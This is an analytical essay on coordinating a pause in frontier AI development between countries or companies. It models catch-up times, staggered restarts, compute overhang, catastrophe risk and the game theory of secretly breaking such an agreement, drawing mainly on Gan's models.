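A follower that restarts while the leader is still paused gains ground, though more and more slowly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long a follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The same equations can show how far a gap of three, six or twelve months between restart dates would set each side back.

### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

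Let *G* be the capability gap, *G*₀ its size on the day the leader stops, and *a* the follower's monthly progress from its own research. Copying adds δ*G* a month, where δ is again the share of the gap that copying closes. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks at the follower's full speed:

*dG*/*dt* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

The solution falls steeply at first and then flattens:

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) × *e*^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

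The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens after

*catch-up time* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀ ÷ *a*

The ratio *u* is the follower's gain from copying divided by its gain from its own research, measured on the day the leader stops. If *u* is 4, the follower is gaining four times as much from copying as from its own research.

Catching up takes longer than the lead in months would suggest. A follower that has been keeping pace moves at *a* + δ*G*₀ points a month, so it is *G*₀ ÷ (*a* + δ*G*₀) months behind. If it could hold that speed, it would draw level in exactly that many months. But copying fades as the gap closes, and near the end the follower has little besides its own research. The ratio between the two times depends only on *u*:

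*catch-up time* ÷ *lead in months* = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

The ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing, and it rises with *u*.

Gan's figures for the lead and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, which put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the catch-up time is 12 months, copying supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead, 80 percent with a six-month lead, and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

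The evidence for the lead is decent. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI reports. The catch-up time is only a judgment, since no leader has stopped long enough for anyone to measure it. If the true catch-up time is less than a year, followers copy less than Gan assumes, and the leader loses more by waiting.

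### If the follower restarts first

With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, *u* is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.133. The restart figures below are calculated from Gan's constant-speed equations and do not appear in Gan's paper. They assume that both parties stop on the same day and that the leader returns to its old speed when it restarts.

We define the gap between the leader and the follower as 100 points. At its usual speed, the follower gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from copying and 3.4 from its own research. If both parties restart together, the leader also gains 16.7 points a month and the gap stays at 100. The table shows what happens if the follower restarts first.

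| Follower's head start | Follower's progress while the leader waits | Its progress over the same months if both restart | Gap left | Follower's relative recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 41 points | 50 points | 59 points | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 69 points | 100 points | 31 points | 1.45 |
| 12 months | 100 points | 200 points | 0 | 2.0 |

The leader's lead shrinks the most in the first month of waiting. The follower closes the gap by about 16 points in that month, 7 in the seventh and fewer than 4 in the twelfth.

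The follower's relative recovery is well above the 1.01 or 1.02 that seems typical of Japanese prefectures, and it grows with the length of the head start. In Gan's equation, the leader learns nothing from the follower, so its relative recovery is exactly 1. The lockdown result therefore holds only for the follower.

The leader's loss is also partly temporary. If it restarts three months after the follower, the gap is down to 59 points. The follower then has less to copy and gains only about 11 points a month, while the leader gains 16.7. The gap widens again, and the leader recovers half of the remaining loss every ln 2 ÷ δ months, or about 5.2 months. A year after restarting, it is 92 points ahead. If it had instead waited the full 12 months, until the follower caught up, it would be 80 points ahead a year after restarting.

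Gan's full model, in which progress accelerates and compute keeps growing, gives a similar result. If the follower trains throughout while the leader waits 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. The leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability.

In this model, even a very long gap puts the leader behind only temporarily. That could still matter if the follower can do something decisive while it is ahead, such as using its stronger AI in a military confrontation. Gan acknowledges this possibility but does not model what a country would do with the lead.

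### Rivals that are closer together

The result depends on how much the follower copies. If the catch-up time is still 12 months, a three-month head start leaves 46 percent of the gap when the original lead was four months and 66 percent when it was eight. The time a restarted leader takes to recover half of its loss also changes, from about three months to nine and a half months.

Gan also directly varies how much the follower relies on copying, keeping the starting gap at six months and increasing the follower's own research to replace the lost copying. When copying supplies 81 percent of its progress, the follower catches up in 12 months. At 41 percent it takes 7.6 months, and with no copying it takes six. If a follower that copies nothing has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

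American companies probably resemble that last case more than China does. They have a lot of compute and do a lot of original research, and Amodei, whom StanislavKrym quotes, thinks they are rarely more than a few months apart. For a three-month lead and equal compute, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about two and a half months. This is shorter than the lead because the follower now has more compute than the leader had when it covered the same ground.

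A three-month gap between restart dates would therefore erase the leading American company's whole lead, and the company would not automatically regain it. In the Chinese case, the leader recovers because the follower slows down when it has less to copy, but a rival that never depended on copying would not slow down.

### If the leader restarts first

If the leader restarts three months before the follower, it gains 50 points while the follower waits, and the gap grows by half, to 150. The follower then has more to copy than before, so it restarts at about 23 points a month, against the leader's 16.7. Half of the extra 50 points disappear in 5.2 months, and only 10 remain after a year.

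A follower might accept going second on these terms, but the recovery depends on conditions that may not hold, including that the follower can still copy the leader's work. If the leader guards its work better after the pause and halves δ, the gap keeps growing toward 200 points instead of returning to 100, because the follower is now too slow to keep up at the old gap.

The race must also last long enough for the gap to close. Six months after the follower restarts, almost half of the extra gap remains. If capability at that moment decides who wins a market or a war, the follower gains nothing from the gap closing later. In Gan's model of competing companies, for example, the commercial prize depends on who finishes earlier.

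Accelerating progress is a bigger problem because it can widen the capability gap between developers even as the lead in time shrinks. In Gan's 18-month takeoff period, the second half of the capability scale takes only about three months. Suppose two developers have equal compute, do not copy each other, and start three months apart. By Gan's progress formula, the first is ahead by 4 percent of the scale when the second starts, and by 29 percent when the first finishes. The second finishes about five weeks later.

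Copying would narrow that gap, but Gan's fitted rate of 10.6 percent a month is too slow to keep up with the last few months. The constant-speed figures are therefore a better guide to a restart well before AI automates AI research than to one afterward.

### Longer pauses and later dates

In all of these examples, the party that restarts later is also paused for longer. A comparison can separate the two effects by keeping the length of each closure fixed and changing only the dates, as Inoue and colleagues did in their later study.

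Suppose both parties pause for a year, but the follower stops and restarts three months before the leader. The leader gains 50 points while the follower is stopped, and the follower later gains 58 while the leader is stopped, so the gap ends at 92 points. If the leader stops and restarts first, the gap ends at 109. The gap changes much more when both stop on the same day, ending at 59 or 150.

So almost all of the cost comes from pausing for longer than a rival, rather than from restarting on a different date. Negotiators could therefore ask a party that insists on restarting three months early to stop three months early as well, although that party would have to trust the other to stop afterwards.

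A gap in dates can also be a poor measure of how much one developer has held back, as with Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to study a different restriction, Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research.

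In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delays it by 37 days. Each delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new AI model. Researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind, and this limits the delay.

If the 37-day figure also applies to one company acting alone, Anthropic loses more time through its short waits than the two or three days Lifland reported for its six-week delay. Two developers could restart on the same day and still end up a month or more apart because one follows a stricter rule afterwards.

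### The risk of catastrophe when one side waits

Besides lost position, Gan also estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In Gan's model, the danger comes partly from using a powerful AI system and partly from training a stronger one. Once safety research is done, it lowers both risks from then on.

The pause begins when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering. The leader then moves its capability compute into safety research and, by Gan's formulas, learns roughly twice as fast as usual. A year of this makes each later step almost 90 percent less dangerous than it would otherwise be.

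| What the two countries do | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Only the leader pauses, 12 months, with no safety research | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause, 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause, 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause, 36 months | 2.3% | – |

If the first country to finish ends the danger, the leader gets nearly the whole benefit of a 12-month pause by pausing alone. If the follower also pauses, the risk falls only from 29 to 27 percent. In a race, the leader's own models account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk, so making them safer removes most of the danger.

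The main benefit of pausing together is that both countries can pause for longer. If the leader pauses alone, the follower has caught up after 12 months, and the leader cannot wait any longer without falling behind. After a mutual pause, the leader still has its full lead, and the two countries can continue for a second year, which lowers the risk to 7 percent.

Gan did not simulate a common pause followed by separate restarts. A follower that never pauses resembles one that restarts 12 months before the leader, except that it has had no pause in which to do safety research. The two-point difference is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of the gap itself.

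In this comparison, the risk also depends heavily on how the leader spends its pause. If it serves customers and does no safety research, the risk is 71 percent instead of 29. An agreement that fixed the restart date but left the parties free to neglect safety would miss most of the benefit.

### Does the first to finish end the danger?

The low figures depend on the assumption that the first country to build AI that surpasses top experts can stop the other's AI from causing a catastrophe. Gan suggests a "defensive intervention" as an example and says that the assumption is not a result of the model. If the assumption is wrong, the follower continues to the end with weaker safeguards, and the risk after a two-year mutual pause is 79 percent instead of 7.

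This is uncertain. A leader with much stronger AI might be able to protect computer networks and offer the follower safer methods. But stopping a nuclear-armed rival from finishing its own system could start a war, a risk the model does not include.

If the first to finish can't end the danger, the follower's safety work matters more than the restart dates. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the follower learns equally fast, the risk after a one-sided pause falls from 94 to 62 percent. If the follower keeps its slower program but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent. A leader worried about a follower restarting early might therefore do better to share safety research with it than to hurry its own restart.

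### When the leader slows down without stopping

A leader could also restart slowly, as Lifland recommends if talks with China fail. In Gan's constant-speed equations, a follower can never overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With the numbers above, that minimum is a fifth of the leader's old speed. In the full model, the leader stays ahead with 0.86 percent of its compute in capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed.

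However, the leader can lower the risk by going faster than the slowest speed that keeps its lead. If it goes about that slowly and keeps its usual safety program, it finishes after almost four years, and the risk is 72 percent. Most of the risk comes from the follower, which has all that time to cause an accident. The best constant share is 2.5 percent, which lowers the risk to 57 percent. Spending 5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety lowers it to 41 percent. Again, this assumes that the danger ends when one of them finishes. If it doesn't, the slower pace is safer, with a risk of 72 percent against 83.

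The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather slow the later part of takeoff, because more capable AI systems could then help with safety research. In Gan's model, this backfires if only the leader slows down. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and making its researchers use older models raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader when AI is already very capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

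That is a reason to worry more about a gap between restart dates late in takeoff than about the same gap at the beginning. It doesn't refute the AI Futures Project's argument for slowing everyone down late in takeoff, because a follower bound by the same rule couldn't catch up with the leader.

The leader can also lose less by waiting if it protects its work. If it halves the rate at which the follower copies, the follower needs 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. Gan does not estimate the cost of such protection or assess whether it is feasible.

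### Where the risk figures come from

Nobody has estimated these probabilities from data. Like Gan's model of competing companies, this one assumes that compute doubles every six months, and it takes the length of takeoff and the risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumed that half of the danger at full speed comes from models in use and half from training stronger ones, that three quarters of the danger arises in the second half of the capability scale, and that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

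We also cannot use the model to test whether pausing works, because Gan assumed that it does. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause with an ordinary safety program would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, as much as the AI Futures Project expects from strict safety rules. If a year of safety research would accomplish much less, we should expect smaller differences between racing and pausing.

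Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range. If the risk from a single developer at full speed is 25 percent, the risk from a race between the two countries is 28 percent, and any pause can remove much less risk.

A slower takeoff makes the follower's cooperation more valuable. When takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, a race carries a risk of 87 percent. The leader's best one-sided pause, which has to start almost 15 months into takeoff, lowers this to 49 percent. A two-year mutual pause lowers it to 26 percent, and a three-year one to 10 percent. The leader can no longer get most of the benefit alone, because the safety problem now takes longer to solve and the leader still can't pause for much more than a year.

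### Would a leader let a follower go first?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study when a state would choose to hold back. In their model, two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safer. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's choice depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, and how uncertain it is whether anyone can build superintelligence.

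For some values, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower sees a small chance to overtake and does not think a catastrophe would be bad enough to deter it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". After a coordinated pause, it would mean the follower restarts alone and the leader knowingly lets it.

This could be reasonable for an American government that believes China needs a year to catch up. But the game has no dates, so it can't show how many months the leader would tolerate. In the example above, more than two thirds of the gap would be gone after six months.

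Roussel and colleagues find that when rivals are near parity, a race is usually the only stable outcome, because each side has a good chance of winning by cutting corners. They modeled states, but American AI companies are much closer to parity with one another than the United States is with China. If companies reason the same way, the leading one would probably respond to a rival's early restart within weeks.

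## Whether restarting all at once is dangerous in itself

If the leading American company would restart within weeks of a rival that restarted early, a pause among American companies will probably end with nearly all of them training again at once, whether or not they agreed on a date. None of them would lose much ground to the others. But each would have more chips than when it stopped, and perhaps new ideas it had not been allowed to use, so it could make faster progress than before the pause. This stored-up capacity is called an overhang.

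The overhang grows with the length of the pause, so staggering the restarts doesn't remove it, and developers that restart later have even more of it. However, staggering lets the others learn from the first developer's run and hold back if something goes wrong. If everyone resumes on the same day, inspectors have to check several unusually fast runs in the same months.

### How much faster development would resume

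In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long the takeoff period would last after a pause at its start. Without a pause it takes 18 months at full speed. After a 12-month pause it takes 11.2 months, and after a 24-month pause only 6.5. A year's pause therefore delays the finish by about five months. The formula is

*months needed* = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (*e*^(γΔ) − 1) × *e*^(−γ*d*)]

Here Δ is the 18 months, *d* is the length of the pause and γ is the growth rate of research capacity. The term *e*^(γΔ) − 1 measures the fixed amount of research that the stretch requires. The developer's capacity grows while it waits, so it can do that research in less time. The last factor, *e*^(−γ*d*), accounts for this.

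Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every twelve months. A developer that pauses for a year therefore restarts at twice the speed it had when it stopped. Work that would have taken 18 months without the pause still takes more than nine, because the developer would also have gained compute during those 18 months.

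The result depends heavily on the assumed growth in compute. If compute doubled only once a year during the pause, a two-year pause would speed up the restart no more than a one-year pause does in Gan's calibration. The formula leaves out any better algorithms that researchers find during the pause.

### When catching up lowers the risk

Faster development is not necessarily more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger into state hazard, which comes from models in use, and step hazard, which comes from training stronger ones. State hazard adds up every month, while step hazard adds up with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. A developer that makes the same gains faster therefore faces the same step hazard but less state hazard, because it spends less time with each dangerous model.

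Gan tests this with a single developer whose safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards), because the early model is not very dangerous. Faster progress afterwards reduces it by 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent. But a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer spends a year with a much more dangerous model.

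This assumes that the monthly danger from training rises in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed instead quadruples the monthly danger, a developer that moves twice as fast spends half as long on each step at four times the monthly danger, so each step is twice as dangerous in total. Gan's equations then imply that the same early pause would raise the risk by about three percentage points, though this calculation is not in Gan's paper. Nobody has measured how danger depends on speed, but it could well rise faster than speed because testers would have less time to examine each model before the next one arrived.

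*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds a similar tradeoff for technology in general. If a risky technology already exists, stagnation isn't safe, and the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high. An earlier version (2024) gives two reasons: faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and a richer society will give up more for safety.

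They also give the exception, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. If the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each increase in speed adds more danger than the last, faster growth raises the risk from new experiments.

Convexity makes stopping and then sprinting especially dangerous. Suppose the monthly hazard is the square of the speed, and a developer has 20 months to gain 100 points of capability. At a steady 5 points a month, the total hazard is 20 × 25 = 500 units. If the developer waits ten months and then gains 10 points a month, the total is 10 × 100 = 1,000. The steady pace is better unless the developer learns enough about safety during the wait to offset the extra hazard.

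### How much safety research changes the answer

In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research at the usual rate does reduce every later hazard, by 8.3 percent. A 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety then leaves a 20 percent risk if the developer restarts at full speed and a 15 percent risk if it returns only to its old pace. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the pause in the full-speed case begins six weeks later. A slow restart might therefore lower the risk by five percentage points, while the pause itself lowers it by more than fifty.

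Because compute has grown, after a year the developer can reproduce its original research path at the old pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy relies on this growth. The developer uses all its compute for safety research for up to a year, then develops at exactly the old speed.

In the strictest version, all the spare compute stays in safety research after the restart, and customers get nothing until month 30. This loses 13 percent of the value of five years of services and leaves a 2 percent risk. In a less strict version, the developer learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This loses 4.1 percent of that value and leaves an 8 percent risk.

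Gan mainly asks whether a regulator could promise both that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling of about 1.6 percent per company and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. The delay has to be limited because a rival might otherwise catch up.

Without safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the combined ceiling for three companies, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Even with every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes 17.2. Developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, a regulator can't keep both promises under any policy. With learn-then-replay, a regulator can keep both if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive. Nobody knows the real figure, so a regulator can't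 honestly make both promises yet.

Under many assumptions, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The paper considers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day, so it counts delay as a harm. Pausing later gives safety researchers stronger models to study and work with.

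Gan's calculations give this only limited support. A pause about halfway through takeoff is best if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Even then, waiting for the best moment lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent. If only one of those conditions holds, pausing at or near the start is best.

Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists a compute overhang, secret development and cheating on agreements among the ways this could happen.

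### Dry tinder

Plan A would let a much larger overhang build up, because it limits AI capability for a decade while chip production continues. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

Under the plan, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the plan. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year could take a day.

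Gan's formula predicts slower but still alarmingly fast takeoffs. The 18-month takeoff would last about three months with a hundred times as much compute, and nine or ten days with ten thousand times as much.

Algorithms discovered but left unused during the pause would make a restart more dangerous. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms if they publish them, while governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A party that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods at once, and by then many more companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge to do so. If everyone restarted, the race would be faster and have more participants than the one the pause had interrupted. Davidson points out that if a secret project could win within a week, each party would be tempted to restart before someone else did.

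This argument applies mainly if the deal collapses. If the parties restart as planned, they raise the capability limit gradually, so nobody uses the whole overhang at once.

How much the tinder matters also depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a pause. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up hardly changes the odds. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk was only 10 percent, the plan could make things much worse.

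### Threatening to destroy the chips

In its proposals for domestic pacing, the AI Futures Project says that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. In Plan A, it proposes mutually assured compute destruction to address this risk. Making progress reversible is one of Plan A's four principles, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

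As Davidson describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centers in Canada on the same terms. If either side broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy that side's data centers.

Each side would have to detect a violation within days, or the explosion might already be over. A violator could also copy its model weights and new methods elsewhere before the attack, disable the shutdown controls in its chips and send troops to defend its data centers. The arrangement gets harder still with three powers. If China could reach some of Europe's data centers but the United States could not, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

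Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. The same logic would discourage China from destroying the chips in American data centers, because the United States would then destroy China's.

China would also weaken its position by going through with it. Under the plan, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but some chips would survive in storage, where the American advantage is ten to one. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

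Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. Governments would also have to trust AI with this decision while they were still restricting AI because they did not trust it enough.

Davidson instead leans toward freezing chip production first and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips already built. The disadvantages are that software leaks more easily to secret projects, and that smaller models with reasoning humans can't read may be harder to make safe than large models that reason in plain text.

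An older forum post, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, also finds that pausing software improvements can raise the maximum speed of takeoff if advanced AI is close. In its model, one kind of overhang can shrink only if others grow.

### Reasons to doubt the overhang argument

The overhang argument assumes that companies will keep buying chips during the pause, but a long pause could reduce their orders. In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever developers do, so the model can't include this effect. However, companies would still need chips to serve customers, and Plan A calls for chip production to continue.

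More chips also can't speed up everything. Some experiments take a week however many chips are available, and researchers have to see the result before planning the next one. Compressing a year into a day would require removing nearly every such delay, so the 600-fold figure is probably far too high.

Even a large overhang is only a side effect of a pause. It would outweigh the benefits only if the pause lasted long enough for compute to accumulate and yet produced little useful safety research. Gan's results suggest that this could happen, but only if safety research were almost worthless or the danger rose very steeply with speed. The overhang is therefore a better argument for restarting slowly than for never pausing.

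### Ways to restart slowly

A developer does not have to use all its new capacity on the first day. The table compares four limits on how it restarts. The percentages are Gan's estimates of the risk from two racing countries. With no limits, the estimate is 80 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger.

| Limit after the pause | If everyone adopts it | If only the leader adopts it |
|---|---|---|
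| A compute limit that rises in steps | Can hold everyone near the old pace | Affordable against a distant follower, expensive against an equal rival |
| At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety | Slows everyone after a short pause, but much less after a long one | Helps: about 41% |
| AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Slows the later, more dangerous stage most | Backfires: about 87% |
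| A 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | A short delay, with time for testing | Affordable, but with little benefit |

By Gan's equations, a compute limit would reproduce the old pace if it started at the amount each developer used for capability research before the pause and then doubled every six months. Better algorithms would still make development faster, so the early limits should probably be lower. If only one of two equal companies kept to this limit after a year's pause, it would finish nearly seven months after the one that used all its compute. An American leader that did this could still stay ahead of the follower in Gan's calibration, because the follower's research is much slower.

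Governments could also limit the overhang itself. In Plan A, they auction permits for new computing capacity and robots, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*.

The AI Futures Project's compute shares leave 5 percent of a developer's compute for capability research. In Gan's model, a developer has 16 times as much compute after a two-year pause, so 5 percent of it is more than the half it used for capability research before the pause. The shares would have to become stricter to have much effect. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

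The same shares do help when only the leader adopts them, because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff and allow more safety research. But if the follower still poses a danger after the leader finishes, the risk is 86 percent, compared with 99 percent in an unrestricted race.

If researchers had to use older models, the public would also probably get each model before its developer could use it for AI research, and AI systems would take longer to become able to sabotage that research. But auditors would have to decide which uses count as research. Gan's estimate of the harm when only the leader follows the rule may be too high for a nine-month lag, since the lag in *Risk Ceilings* is 21 months.

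Anthropic's wait is the same rule with a much shorter delay, and it lets a company test a new model before relying on it. A company with a lead of a few months can wait the 37 days that Gould and Bostock calculated and still be ahead.

A fixed wait has more effect when development is faster, unlike a percentage of compute. If a ten-day takeoff passed through five generations of models, five two-week waits could add ten weeks, although researchers could keep using older models during them. The wait would therefore slow development much more after a long pause if every company observed it, but a company that observed it alone might lose to a rival that didn't.

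## Whether an agreement can govern its own end

If one party has already resumed training in secret, the others will be behind when the agreed restart date arrives. A joint restart therefore requires the pause to hold until then. The parties must also agree on an end date, which companies can do only if the law allows it.

### The temptation to restart in secret

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause between two countries as a game they play at each review date. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to stay paused or secretly restart, without knowing the other's choice. If inspectors discover a secret restart in time, the other country can restart too.

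| Outcome for a country | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| It restarts secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both stay paused | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other trains | 0.6 |

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one trains unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one trains and 40 percent if both do. Training reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A successful secret restart therefore yields 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while a mutual pause yields 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. These numbers are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control.

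This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by restarting, whatever the other does. A country that discovers the other has secretly restarted also does better by restarting than by waiting (a payoff of 1.0 against 0.6), so its threat to restart in response is believable.

Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation depends on how much both countries fear losing control of AI. If both think it would be bad enough, each prefers to pause even if the other races. If they fear it somewhat less, each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections help by reassuring each country that the other has paused. Even in Gan's example, the temptation disappears if a country thinks that training alone carries more than a 34 percent chance of catastrophe, though this threshold comes from a calculation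 that is not in the paper.

### How much monitoring a pause needs

The response window, *w*, is the time a paused country has to detect and answer a secret restart before it loses its position. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret program, in findings per month. They discover it in time with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A country has no reason to cheat if

2.5 ≥ (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 + *e*^(−*mw*) × 3.2

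Rearranging this gives the least monitoring that deters a secret restart:

*m* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ *w* = 0.383 ÷ *w*

Monitoring at a rate of *m* findings per month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A mutual pause gives each country 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Monitoring within this limit can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

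The window starts at 12 months, the follower's catch-up time. To deter secret restarts, inspectors then need to catch only about 32 percent of them in time, because a country loses 1.5 if it is caught and gains 0.7 if it is not.

A rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a government might want better odds. According to Gan's formula, reducing the rival's success rate to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

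### Why the response window shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can catch up faster, even though the leader's visible lead hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings per month needed | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
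| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation holds through month 18.9. After that, each country gets less from the pause than the 1.0 it could get by racing. Inspections could still deter cheating in month 24, but neither country would be willing to pay for them.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation through month 31.8. Doubling it rules out an agreement from the start, because the window would have to be nearly 14 months. Cooperation ends in month 10.9 if either a country needs two months to restart after an alarm or compute doubles every three months instead of every six. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, it lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

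Nearly equal countries have less time, because a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement is possible at the usual monitoring cost, but at half that cost the window needs to be only 3.45 months, so the two countries could at least begin a pause. If they have equal capability, a secret restart puts one of them ahead immediately, and the outcome depends on how large a lead is decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months, but never starts if six months is enough.

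American companies would do badly in this game, because they are even closer together. But the only punishment in the game is that the other side restarts. A government could also fine companies or close their data centers, which it can inspect much more easily than a foreign country's.

The month 18.9 figure depends on the assumed risks, so it is not a forecast. When Gan uses the risks from the takeoff model instead of the milder ones above, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not respond to a secret restart, and the follower knows this. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, cooperation ends almost immediately, because avoiding a race is worth less. It is much safer to conclude that the window shrinks than to rely on any particular date.

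### What a scheduled restart changes

A scheduled restart limits how long a cheating country can train unopposed, because the other country resumes on the agreed date even if inspectors never discover the secret program. The cheating country can overtake the other only if it can catch up in less time than the pause has left. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, too little time remains after month 31.8. Cheaper monitoring therefore extends cooperation only to that month, as the game does not cover what happens afterwards.

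A shorter pause gets this protection sooner. Judging by the table, the time left in a 24-month pause falls below the catch-up time in about month 16 or 17, before monitoring becomes too expensive. By the same reasoning, a pause of up to about 26 months could hold until its end. Gan does not make this calculation, and it is somewhat optimistic, because a follower that restarts secretly four months before the end can still narrow the gap, and the threat that others will restart is a weak deterrent when they are about to do so anyway.

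Extending a two-year pause would not reset the window, because compute would have kept growing. Plan A's second pause is supposed to last five years, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or some other safeguard. Freezing chip production, which Davidson favors because of the overhang, would also stop the window from shrinking.

### Choosing a condition for the restart

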